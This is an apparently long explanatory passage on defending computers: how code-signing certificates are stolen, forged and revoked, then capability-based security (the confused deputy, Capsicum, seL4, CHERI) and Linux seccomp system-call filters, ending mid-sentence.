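Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, came to light in 2010. It included drivers, programs that often run in the kernel and let the operating system control hardware. The attackers had signed them with private keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. One was Realtek, whose chips are in many ordinary computers. An administrator who had decided to trust Realtek's drivers would have had no reason to suspect the one signed with its stolen key.

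In February 2013 Bit9, which sold allowlisting software, disclosed that intruders had used one of its own certificates to sign malware. Its product trusted files signed by Bit9, so the malware could run on computers that were supposed to block everything unlisted. The attackers apparently found it easier to break into Bit9 than to get around its allowlist. Bit9 said that three customers were affected, and that it had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

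Less prominent publishers also lose control of their signing keys without noticing. Kim and colleagues emailed 23 companies whose certificates had apparently signed malware, and eight replied. Five hadn't known about the problem. One said that all its developers could access the machines that stored its keys.

### Certificates in a false name

An attacker who can't steal a key can try to persuade an authority to issue a certificate. *Certified Malware* describes a certificate in the name of a Korean delivery company, which had probably never released any software. Companies like this are good targets for impersonation because they don't expect anyone to sign programs in their name. Attackers can also register a shell company and apply in its name.

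Others buy certificates from criminals who specialise in obtaining them. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading sellers. According to *The Broken Shield*, which cites that study, an ordinary certificate cost $350 to $1,000, and one that required stricter identity checks cost $1,600 to $3,000. At these prices, a criminal can treat a certificate as disposable.

False identities do much less damage to a company that trusts only publishers it has listed by name. If it lists 20 publishers, a certificate in the name of a Korean delivery firm that isn't on the list doesn't help the attacker. Such a certificate works against companies that accept any valid signature, and against users who feel reassured when Windows displays a verified name. An impostor can still get past the list by obtaining a certificate in the name of a listed publisher. In 2001, the certificate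 authority VeriSign issued two certificates for "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who claimed to work there.

### Compromised builds

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing networks, to companies and government agencies. Attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and installed a program there. When a build started, this program replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key and, from March 2020, distributed it as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it before the security company FireEye discovered the back door that December.

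The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since it was signed. No one had stolen a key or lied to a certificate authority. A hash rule wouldn't have helped much either, because an administrator approving the update would have taken the hash from the infected file.

Malware can spread this way without anyone choosing a target. The Induc virus, discovered in 2009, infected computers that had the Delphi programming tools and inserted itself into every program built on them. Kim and colleagues found it on 93,016 machines in Symantec's data, only 180 of which were used to compile Delphi programs. Some of the developers signed their infected programs and released them as usual.

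### Genuine drivers with flaws

A publisher can also sign a program in good faith and discover later that it has a dangerous flaw. Such flaws are particularly serious in drivers, because an attacker who controls a driver in the kernel can switch off security software.

In February 2020 the security company Sophos described attacks with ransomware called RobbinHood. The attackers brought along a driver from the motherboard manufacturer Gigabyte that had a known flaw and a valid signature. Windows would load it even on a computer without Gigabyte hardware. The attackers used the flaw to turn off Windows' check for driver signatures, then loaded their own driver, which shut down the victim's antivirus program.

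Revoking Gigabyte's certificate might also have blocked many harmless drivers signed with it. Microsoft instead maintains a blocklist of particular drivers, which Windows 11 has enforced by default since its 2022 update. Microsoft warns that the list doesn't include every driver with a known flaw, because blocking one that people depend on can stop their computers from working properly. In 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that Windows 10 computers were still using a version of the list from 2019.

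### How long abused certificates last

To see how common these failures were, Kim and colleagues started with files that Symantec's antivirus products had detected on customers' computers. They kept only those that at least 20 antivirus engines flagged as malicious, and excluded software that was merely unwanted. This left 189 pieces of malware with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates.

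| How the attacker got the signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stolen key | 72 |
| Stolen identity | 22 |
| Shell company | 5 |
| Infected developer's machine | 3 |
| Unknown | 9 |

The researchers inferred theft when the same certificate had signed both malware and harmless programs, so some of the 72 may not have been stolen. The sample is also small because the criteria were strict. Requiring only five engines to agree would have produced 1,136 files.

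All 111 certificates had expired by the time of the study, but 109 of the 189 files still had valid signatures because of their timestamps. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the certificates. Kim and colleagues estimated that 80% of abused certificates remain a threat for more than 5.6 years after they first sign malware.

*The Broken Shield* gives a much shorter delay because it considers only certificates that authorities eventually revoked. For 254 of these, the median time between the first detection of the malware and the revocation was 38 days. The mean was 171 days, and the slowest revocation took more than four years. Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone reported the problem, but authorities may not have heard about many of these cases promptly.

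Authorities can't revoke a certificate if nobody notices the abuse. To estimate how many cases went unnoticed, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one survey finds *n*₁ abused certificates, another finds *n*₂, and *p* of them appear in both, then the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *p*.

For example, suppose one survey finds 100 certificates and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The second survey found 40% of the first survey's certificates, so it probably found about 40% of all certificates, which puts the total at about 200. Using data from Symantec and from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, the researchers estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 abused certificates were in use and unrevoked at any one time in mid-2017. On average, the estimate was 2.74 times the number they could observe. The real number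 was probably higher, because security companies share samples with each other, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

The most recent large study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem has persisted. Zhao and colleagues collected malware that attackers had signed with 11,797 certificates from trusted authorities. The authorities had revoked 17.6% of the certificates, compared with 24% in *Certified Malware*. The lower percentage doesn't prove that authorities have become less strict, because Zhao and colleagues counted a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus engines flagged it. Of the 228,206 malware files, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's signature check.

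They also found that malware signed with a stolen key went undetected for 66 days on average, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity. This comparison rests on the few hundred certificates whose type of abuse they could determine, but it makes sense because a stolen key comes with the reputation of a real software company. In 78% of thefts, the certificate was still used to sign harmless programs afterwards, which suggests that the owner hadn't noticed the theft.

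### Why revocation disables legitimate software

A certificate authority that revokes a code-signing certificate has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Only signatures timestamped before that date stay valid. Suppose an authority issues a certificate in January. The publisher signs version 1 of its program in March and version 2 in August. A thief signs one piece of malware in June and another in October. In December the authority has to choose the revocation date.

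| Revocation applies from | Legitimate versions it invalidates | Malware that stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 and 2 | None |
| June | 2 | None |
| October | None | The June malware |

June is the best choice, but the authority will choose it only if someone has found the June malware. If the authority knows only about the October file, it has to guess. Choosing January is safe for people who might receive the malware, but every customer who allowlists this publisher loses both versions of the program until the publisher re-signs them with a new certificate.

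In Stuxnet's case, Realtek's certificate was revoked as of the date the malware was signed, which also invalidated the legitimate files Realtek had signed after that date.

Authorities usually try to spare legitimate software by setting a revocation date later than the certificate's date of issue, so that earlier signatures stay valid. *The Broken Shield* found that they did this in 83% of 5,410 revocations. Sometimes the date was too late. Of the 891 such certificates the researchers could check, 45 had been used to sign malware before the revocation date, which left 250 malicious files with valid signatures. A summary table in the same paper gives higher figures, 62 certificates and 402 files. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, in *Certified PUP*, proposed revoking abused certificates from the date of issue, which would remove this error but disable more legitimate programs.

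Authorities revoked only 15% of the stolen certificates in *Certified Malware*, but four of the five that belonged to shell companies. The damage that revocation does to legitimate software may help to explain the difference, since a shell company has no honest customers to complain.

Even a well-chosen date has no effect if the customer's computer doesn't learn of the revocation. Windows generally accepted a signature when it couldn't check whether the certificate had been revoked, as browsers did with websites. Kim and colleagues found 788 certificates that didn't include an address for checking revocation. For others, the address no longer worked. One address belonged to a reseller that had left the business, and its domain name was for sale. A buyer could have reported that all the certificates using that address were revoked, or that none were.

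Zhao and colleagues describe "ghost certificates", which an authority can no longer revoke because the certificates it used to sign its revocation lists are no longer valid. Windows has also loaded drivers whose certificates had been revoked, according to research published by Gen Digital on DirtyMoe, malware that signs its driver with stolen certificates.

### Hardware keys, shorter lifetimes and cloud signing

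Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep code-signing keys in secure hardware, such as a USB token, that won't release a copy. Certificate authorities had agreed on a similar requirement in 2016, but *Certified Malware* found that only one of the ten largest was following it. Hardware makes it much harder to steal a key and use it elsewhere. It doesn't stop an intruder on the publisher's network from using a connected device to sign malware, and it doesn't protect against SolarWinds-style attacks or an impostor who receives their own token.

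Code-signing certificates issued since March 2026 also expire sooner, after at most 460 days instead of 39 months. Unlike a website's certificate, a program's timestamped signature remains valid after its certificate expires, so the shorter lifetime limits only how long a thief can sign new malware.

Cloud signing services shorten certificate lifetimes much further. Microsoft's service, launched as Trusted Signing, keeps the keys on Microsoft's own hardware and issues certificates that last three days. Criminals have also signed up for it. In March 2025, the news site BleepingComputer reported that researchers had found malware signed with these certificates. Timestamps kept the signatures valid after the three days, until Microsoft revoked the certificates.

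Three-day certificates make revocation less destructive. If a publisher signs programs for a year with one certificate, revoking it from its date of issue can disable a year's releases. Revoking a three-day certificate the same way affects at most three days' releases. The certificate authority therefore has less reason to hesitate, or to guess at a later date from which the revocation should apply.

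None of these measures stops an attacker from coming back under a new name. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 groups of certificates, each apparently obtained by a single holder, sometimes with small changes to the name, such as a capital I in place of the l in "Apple". In 315 cases, malware authors used the extra certificates to continue signing malware after a revocation.

### Old signatures and 1024-bit keys

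Many code signatures use RSA, an algorithm whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. Older certificates often used products 1,024 bits long, and current ones use at least 2,048. Because timestamps keep old signatures valid indefinitely, an advance in breaking 1,024-bit RSA could matter long after publishers stopped using it.

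In September 2026 researchers showed how to forge some 1024-bit signatures without factoring the key, using 1,380 core-years of work (a core-year is one year of work by a single processor core). Factoring the key would take 500,000 to 1 million core-years, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the work needed for a forgery to 391 core-years. Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026) summarises DeepMind's two papers.

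The forgery method is a poor way to attack old signed programs. The attacker first needs about 4 billion signatures from the publisher's own signing device, on data the attacker chooses, which would take 46 days at 1,000 signatures a second. An intruder with that much access could have the device sign malware instead. The method also doesn't apply if the device computes the hash itself. Windows code signatures use hashes of at most 32 bytes, and for hashes of that length DeepMind has only estimated the resources its improved method would need, without running it on keys of realistic size.

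Factoring would be more dangerous because it requires only the public key, which comes with every signed program. DeepMind's other paper proposes a way to factor many 1024-bit keys together. The preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key, and each further key would then take about a thirtieth as much, or roughly 17,000 to 33,000 core-years. No one has implemented it yet, but the public record for ordinary factoring is getting closer to 1024 bits. In September an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit number, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

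A thief who factored a publisher's old key would still need a timestamp from before the certificate expired, and an honest timestamping authority would supply today's date. To forge an earlier timestamp, the thief could also factor a timestamping authority's old key, if that key was equally short and computers still trusted it. This second step would take much less computation if the thief factored keys in bulk.

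RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against DeepMind's methods, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). On 2 December, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies didn't name an algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026).

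A company that still depends on a program with a 1024-bit signature can list the program's hash and remove the publisher rule. A program this old probably no longer gets updates, so the hash rule will need little upkeep.

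## Least authority and capability-based security

Hash and publisher rules control whether a program may start, but once it is running, it normally has all the rights of the person who started it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire in *Paradigm Regained*. The game needs to draw in its own window, respond to the mouse and perhaps save a file. On the common operating systems of 2003, it could also search the player's email for something to sell, without breaking any of the system's rules. An approved word processor that has opened an infected document could do the same.

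A company has to keep the word processor on its allowlist because people need it, but the company can also apply default-deny to what the program does while it runs.

### Permission and authority

Under "least privilege", one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This limits the harm an error or attack can do. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to check when a privilege is misused.

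A program with few privileges of its own can still do a lot if other programs act for it. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions are what it can do directly, and its authority is everything it can cause, including through other programs.

Least authority means limiting everything a program can cause, directly or through other programs, to what its task needs. Suppose an office installs a calendar add-on whose only permission is to send messages to the backup program. The backup program can read and replace every file, and it restores an old version of any file on request. The add-on can't open the payroll file, but it can have this month's payroll replaced with last year's, so its authority extends far beyond its one permission. To limit that authority, the backup program could accept the add-on's requests only for the calendar's own files.

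Authority is harder to check than permission because it depends on how other programs behave. An administrator can get a cautious answer by assuming that every program is hostile and following the chains of permissions. If no chain leads from an add-on to a payroll file, the file is safe from the add-on. If there is a chain, the file may or may not be safe.

A program's needs are also hard to specify in advance. A word processor might need access to one letter this morning and a different one this afternoon. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2004) argue in *The Structure of Authority* that treating security as a separate concern has failed for this reason, since a separate security layer has no information about what least authority would be.

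### Rows and columns of the access matrix

An access matrix is a table that shows which rights each user or program has to each resource. This one describes part of a shared computer:

| | Statistics file | Billing file | Customer's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compiler** | write | write | none |
| **Billing program** | none | write | none |
| **Customer** | none | none | write |

An access-control list is one column of the access matrix, stored with the file it applies to, as in Multics. A capability system stores the rows instead. Each program holds a list of capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant the right to use it.

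Since the rows and columns of the matrix contain the same entries, many people conclude that the two schemes are equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this a myth in *Capability Myths Demolished*. The matrix records who has which rights at one moment, but it doesn't show how programs use those rights or pass them on. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

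Access-control lists and capabilities differ partly in how a program refers to a file. Under access-control lists, a program can name any file, whether or not it has any right to it, and the operating system checks whether the list allows the access. Under capabilities, a program can refer to a file only by presenting its right to use that file.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate least authority with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the program cp two file names. cp has to open the files itself, and because the user might have typed any names, it needs access to every file the user can open. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files and gives cat two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for open files. cat needs no other access for this job, although Unix gives it the rest of the user's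 rights.

The schemes also differ in how finely they distinguish programs. An access-control list must identify each user or program it lists, which is difficult for programs that constantly start and stop. Designers therefore list user accounts instead, so all of a user's programs have the same rights. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-control list system that treated each running program separately, whereas every capability system did.

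Capability systems are default-deny without an explicit rule. A new program starts with only the capabilities its creator gives it and has no way even to request anything else.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there.
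2. Customers could tell the compiler where to put debugging output by giving it the name of a file.
3. The billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX. A customer learned its name and gave that name to the compiler.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The compiler's licence covered BILL, so the system agreed.
5. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. Limiting its licence to the statistics file would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it instead.

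Checking file names wouldn't have worked well either. The compiler couldn't refuse all names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only BILL would have been a blocklist, which someone would have had to update whenever another sensitive file appeared there.

Tymshare let programs state whose authority they were using. If the compiler opened the debugging file with the customer's authority, a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and files weren't the only resources to protect. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

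With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the debugging file. A customer who knows the name BILL but has no capability for that file cannot give the compiler access to it. The compiler uses each capability for its intended output and doesn't need to check any names. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a way to get a similar result on Unix, in which a launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the file descriptor to the compiler.

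A capability system can still contain confused deputies. If a careless programmer makes the compiler try every capability it holds until one works, it may use its own capability where it should have used the customer's. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

### Controlling who gets a capability

Critics have often objected that capabilities spread uncontrollably. In 1984 W. E. Boebert described a system with a secret level and a public level. Programs at the secret level can read public files but are barred from writing to them, to prevent leaks. In Boebert's attack, a public program that has a capability to write to a public file stores the capability in that file. A secret program reads the file, gets the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

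Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, so the secret program could read the file's data without obtaining a capability from it. In most of these systems, a program can also pass a capability only to a program it already has access to, so two groups of programs with no connection cannot create one. The attack succeeds where a capability is just a string of bits that anyone can copy. Even the stricter systems may not stop covert channels, in which one program signals to another by, for example, varying how busy the processor is. Miller and Shapiro leave these out of their analysis.

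Another common objection is that nobody can take a capability back. This is literally true, but a program can hand out access in a form that it can switch off. Suppose a manager wants to lend a contractor access to a customer file for a week:

1. The manager's program creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file.
2. It gives the contractor's program a capability for the forwarder and keeps control of the forwarder's off switch.
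3. When the week is over, the manager's program switches the forwarder off. The contractor still has the capability, but it no longer leads to the file.

If the contractor has passed the capability to a colleague, the colleague loses access as well. David Redell described this method in 1974. The manager has to set it up in advance, because a direct capability to the file can't be withdrawn after it is handed over. Capabilities also make it harder to find out who has access. With an access-control list, an auditor can read the names beside the file, but with capabilities this information is spread among the programs that hold them.

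Gutmann (2015) was not persuaded by *Capability Myths Demolished*, writing in a mailing-list message that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that needn't work in practice. For confinement and revocation, this criticism is too harsh, because working systems such as KeyKOS had implemented both. But few people used those systems, so there is little evidence of how well ordinary programmers and administrators would manage with them.

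### Can a right leak?

Before granting a right, an owner might want to know whether it could end up with someone untrustworthy. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

Their model consists of an access matrix and a set of commands that change it. A command first checks whether certain rights are present. It can then add or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects (such as programs) and objects (such as files). For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell of the matrix that didn't contain it before.

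The proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the matrix. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the machine's current position on the tape.
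4. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones. If the machine runs past the end of the tape used so far, the command also creates a new subject.
5. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary right will leak. Restricting the commands can make the question answerable:

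| Restriction | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands can add but never delete or destroy | No |
| Commands can't create subjects or objects | Yes, but probably only in exponential time |
| Each command makes a single change | Yes |
| The particular rules that Jones, Lipton and Snyder studied in 1976 | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* covers the case without deletion, and O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* describes the fast one. For single-change commands, Harrison and colleagues calculated that if a leak is possible, at most

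*g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1

commands need to come before it, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, *s* the number of subjects and *o* the number of objects, including the subjects. With three kinds of right, two subjects and five objects, that is 55 commands, so an algorithm can in principle try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a related proof that had wrongly treated these systems as though rights only accumulate.

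Commands that can make only one change are too limited for real systems. Creating a file and making someone its owner takes two changes. If they happen in separate commands, nothing links the new file to the person who created it.

Like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, the 1976 result shows that no method works in every case, though a method can still succeed in particular cases. Harrison and colleagues said so, and Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the paper as showing that the question is never decidable. Designers should therefore choose analysable rules for passing on rights. If capabilities can move only along existing connections, for example, an administrator can rule out many leaks by checking that no path exists.

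### Polaris and the file dialog

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard tried to bring least authority to Windows XP without changing Windows or its applications. Their program, Polaris, ran each protected application in a separate user account with very few permissions. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file to a folder that the restricted account could use and opened the copy in Excel. A synchroniser kept the copy and the original the same. Excel had no permission to change the original, but it had the authority to do so through the synchroniser until the synchroniser stopped.

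If the user then chose "Open" from Excel's menu, Polaris replaced the usual dialog with its own, which could show all the user's files. Excel received only the file the user picked. Choosing a file also granted Excel access to it, so the user didn't have to answer a separate security question. An employee who clicks "Allow" on every warning does less damage under such a system, because there are fewer warnings and choosing a file already shows what the employee wants.

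Beginning in June 2005, 15 people at HP's laboratories, 10 elsewhere in the company, and some outsiders used an early version. One executive used it for several days without knowing it was there. The researchers reported that viruses ran in several people's protected applications without harming the rest of their files. The pilot had no comparison group and was too small to estimate an infection rate.

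It did reveal practical problems. Many games didn't work, and spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets worked badly, because the user had chosen only one of the files. Windows also let any program send commands to another program's window, which gave malware a way out of the restricted account. Blocking those commands interfered with copying and pasting text, so the researchers had to find a workaround. A virus could still send the open document over the internet, because the 2006 version didn't restrict network access. HP had no plans at the time to make Polaris a product.

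### Capsicum and seL4

Capsicum, which Watson, Anderson and colleagues at Cambridge and Google presented in 2010, adds capabilities to the Unix-like system FreeBSD. It builds them from file descriptors, which programs already used. An ordinary descriptor can allow more than its holder needs. For example, a descriptor opened only for reading can still let a program change the file's permissions. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 separate rights the holder has.

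In Capsicum, a program opens the files it needs, then enters "capability mode", which it can't leave. From then on it can't open files by name or reach other resources through system-wide names. Capsicum also applies default-deny to system settings. Of about 3,000 settings, the program can use only the 30 or so that the designers explicitly permitted.

The researchers adapted several existing programs. Tcpdump, which displays network traffic and had a history of security flaws, needed only two extra lines of code to enter capability mode. It then could not look up computer names, because a shared library opened its settings file only at the first lookup, after tcpdump had entered capability mode. The researchers had to send these lookups through a separate service. The compression program gzip needed 409 extra lines and took about 2.4 milliseconds longer each time it ran.

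Sandboxing Google's Chromium browser with Capsicum took about 100 lines of code, while five other methods on Windows, Mac and Linux took between 200 and 22,350. The line count slightly understates the work Capsicum requires, because Chromium's developers had already done the hard work of splitting the browser into separate processes. Fewer lines leave less room for mistakes, but they don't prove that a sandbox is stronger. In the researchers' tests, using a capability instead of an ordinary descriptor added roughly 0.06 microseconds, or between 4% and 10%, to each operation.

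The seL4 microkernel goes further by basing the whole system on capabilities. A microkernel does very little itself and leaves jobs such as managing files to ordinary programs. In seL4, these programs need capabilities to use memory or communicate with each other. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code matches its specification. The proof depends on assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly, and a system's designer must still decide which program should receive which capability.

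### Capabilities in the processor

CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. Programs find data in memory using pointers, which are normally plain numbers, so a faulty program can calculate the wrong number and read or overwrite other data. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities that also record which stretch of memory the program may use and whether it may read, write or run what is there. A hidden mark shows that a capability is genuine, and the processor removes the mark if a program tries to forge a capability or widen its access.

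CHERI protects against many attacks that, like Code Red, take over an approved program in memory, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the program running. For example, it could have detected CrowdStrike's software trying to read past the end of its data, but the computers might still have crashed.

Arm built desktop computers called Morello to test CHERI, and universities and companies received them for evaluation, according to the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge. SemiWiki reports that developers have adapted FreeBSD, versions of Linux and some systems for small devices to CHERI. CHERIoT, a project for small devices, announced version 1.0 of its design in November 2025 (CHERIoT, 2025). SCI Semiconductor was then waiting for its first CHERIoT chips from the factory and planned mass production in 2026. RISC-V International, which maintains an open processor design, was working on a standard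 version of CHERI.

CHERI is still far from being used in ordinary office computers. In early 2026 the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption* listed the main obstacles as too few production chips, incompatible programming tools, a shortage of skills, unfinished standards and limited commercial demand. The admission of limited demand is fairly convincing because the alliance exists to promote CHERI. The alliance expects the best early opportunities in embedded devices, telecoms, critical infrastructure and defence, where equipment stays in service for years and often runs old code with memory errors.

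### Why capability systems remained a minority

Commercial operating systems developed around other designs, but not because capabilities were inherently slow or bulky. Hardy found that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists and performed very well. Watson and colleagues note that vendors largely rejected microkernels in favour of larger, faster kernels, and that processors came to offer virtual memory instead of capabilities.

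Existing software then made the default hard to change. Most programs are written to open any file by name, and to convert one, programmers have to find every place where it does so. Watson and colleagues considered programming difficulty the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. The isolated parts of a split program have to exchange messages, which makes the code harder to write and debug. When the researchers split gzip, they forgot to pass the compression setting to the isolated part, so it did the wrong job. They briefly thought gzip had become faster as a result of the split.

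Hardy argued that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, because mixed systems sometimes combined the disadvantages of both approaches. The tcpdump failure partly supports this view. But a pure system requires developers to replace almost everything at once, while Capsicum lets them protect one program at a time. Even gradual approaches have struggled to attract users. CloudABI, which used Capsicum's model to make programs portable between operating systems, ended in 2020 for lack of interest, according to Wikipedia's *Capsicum (Unix)*. Its developers pointed users to the system interface for WebAssembly, a format that lets code written in many languages run in browsers and on servers.

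Lack of familiarity has been an obstacle to capability-based security. *What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017) describes an advocate complaining that there was no good basic introduction to the subject, because most existing material was very long, very old or tied to a particular programming language.

Capability-based security is easier to adopt in new software, which has no old programs to support. Modern JavaScript applications combine modules from many authors, and a module that formats dates does not need to read customer records. Van Cutsem's *Designing Least Authority JavaScript Apps* teaches developers to give each module only the objects it needs. Cloudflare, which runs other companies' code on its servers, has added capability-based ways for separate programs to call each other. *Awesome Ocap*, a directory of capability projects, lists one of these from April 2024 and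 another, Cap'n Web, from September 2025. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes capabilities for AI agents, which can also become confused deputies.

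## System-call filters and process sandboxes

A system-call filter requires much less work from developers than a capability system does. It blocks the system calls that a program doesn't use, often without any change to the program.

A running program can calculate in its own memory without help, but to open a file or use the network it must make a system call, a numbered request to the kernel. Linux 5.5 had 347 system calls on ordinary 64-bit computers, according to *sysfilter* by DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues.

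Default-deny is much easier for system calls than for program files, because Linux gains only a handful of system calls a year and its developers document them. Most programs also use only a fraction of the calls. DeMarinis and colleagues analysed about 30,000 programs from Debian and found that the median program could make 90 different calls and the maximum was 215. Even /bin/false, which does nothing except report failure, could make 40, because the libraries it loads need them to start up.

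Refusing every system call that isn't on a program's allowlist has two benefits. An attacker who takes over the program can't use it for things it was never meant to do, such as starting other programs. The attacker also can't reach flaws in the kernel code behind the refused calls. The second benefit matters most for containers, because containers on a machine share one kernel, and a flaw in it can let an attacker in one container take over the others.

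### How Linux decides on a call

Linux's filtering mechanism is called seccomp. Suppose a program that converts photographs uses it, and someone sends the program a malicious image:

1. Before opening the image, the program gives the kernel a filter, which is a short list of rules about system calls. It also gives up the ability to gain new privileges later.
2. The image exploits a flaw in the program and makes it call execve, which starts another program.
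3. Before acting on the call, the kernel runs the filter on the call's number and arguments.
4. No rule permits execve, so the filter returns its default answer.
5. The kernel does what the answer specifies. It might end the process, for example, or return an error and let the program continue.

The attacker can't remove the filter. A process can add more filters, but the kernel always applies the strictest result among them, and any program the process starts inherits them all.

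A filter also has to check which numbering scheme a system call uses. Many 64-bit computers also accept 32-bit calls, and the same number can refer to different calls in the two schemes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes omitting this check as the biggest pitfall.

Filtering adds little overhead. Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026), in *SysComb*, timed a very simple system call at 166 nanoseconds without a filter and 217 with one. In their tests of nine server programs, seccomp lengthened response times by 0.1% to 10%.

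### Docker, OpenBSD and web browsers

Docker applies one default filter to every container unless the user chooses another. The filter is an allowlist, but it blocks only about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker describes it as "moderately protective" and compatible with a wide range of applications.

Even so, this filter has kept containers from exploiting several serious kernel flaws. Cormack, in *Seccomp What Can It Do For You*, gives two examples, from 2016 and 2020, and Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* adds one from 2022. Because the filter denies by default, containers can't use a new Linux system call until Docker's maintainers permit it. Rossi and colleagues point out that several popular tools for protecting containers use blocklists instead, and an existing blocklist lets a new call through.

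OpenBSD, another Unix-like system, has developers restrict their own programs. A program uses the *pledge(2)* system call to declare which of about three dozen groups of operations it will need. A program that reads files and prints them might promise "stdio rpath". The stdio group covers about 70 basic calls, and rpath lets the program open files for reading. If the program then tries to use the network, the kernel normally kills it. A program can give up more groups as it runs but can't get any back.

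Promises are easier to read than a list of 90 calls but less precise. A program that promises "inet" because it needs to connect to a server is also allowed to accept incoming connections. If a program keeps the right to start other programs, those programs start unrestricted unless it set limits for them in advance.

Browsers divide their work between processes. Chrome handles the contents of web pages in sandboxed processes with very strict filters. When a page needs to do something its process can't, such as read a photograph that the user wants to upload, the process sends a request to a more trusted one, called a broker. The broker can apply rules that a filter can't, such as allowing only the file the user picked. But an attacker who takes over the sandboxed process can send the broker any request, so a mistake in the broker's checks can make the broker a confused deputy, a program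 tricked into misusing its privileges.

Seccomp supports a similar arrangement for other software. A filter can pass a system call to a supervising program, which decides how to handle it and can pass back an open file.

### Where the list comes from

Developers can write a filter by hand, but they often don't know which system calls their program makes because they mostly use library functions, which make the calls for them. Rossi and colleagues report that most applications in practical use install one overly permissive filter at startup and rarely change it.

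A second method is to run the program, record its calls and permit only those. Seccomp has a logging mode for this purpose. Like an allowlist's audit mode, a recording misses anything the program didn't do while it was being recorded. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the database Redis. A recording made while Redis has no clients misses three calls that it uses to save data to disk. With a filter based on that recording, Redis starts normally but fails to save data once clients begin to use it.

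Kang and colleagues recorded the system calls of 71 container images (the packages from which Docker starts containers) with and without simulated clients. In 28 of them, the clients increased the number of different calls by at least 5%. The paper also reports an average increase of 22%, but only for 15 images that the researchers selected for display.

The third method is to work out from a program's instructions which calls it could ever make. The sysfilter tool does this in four steps:

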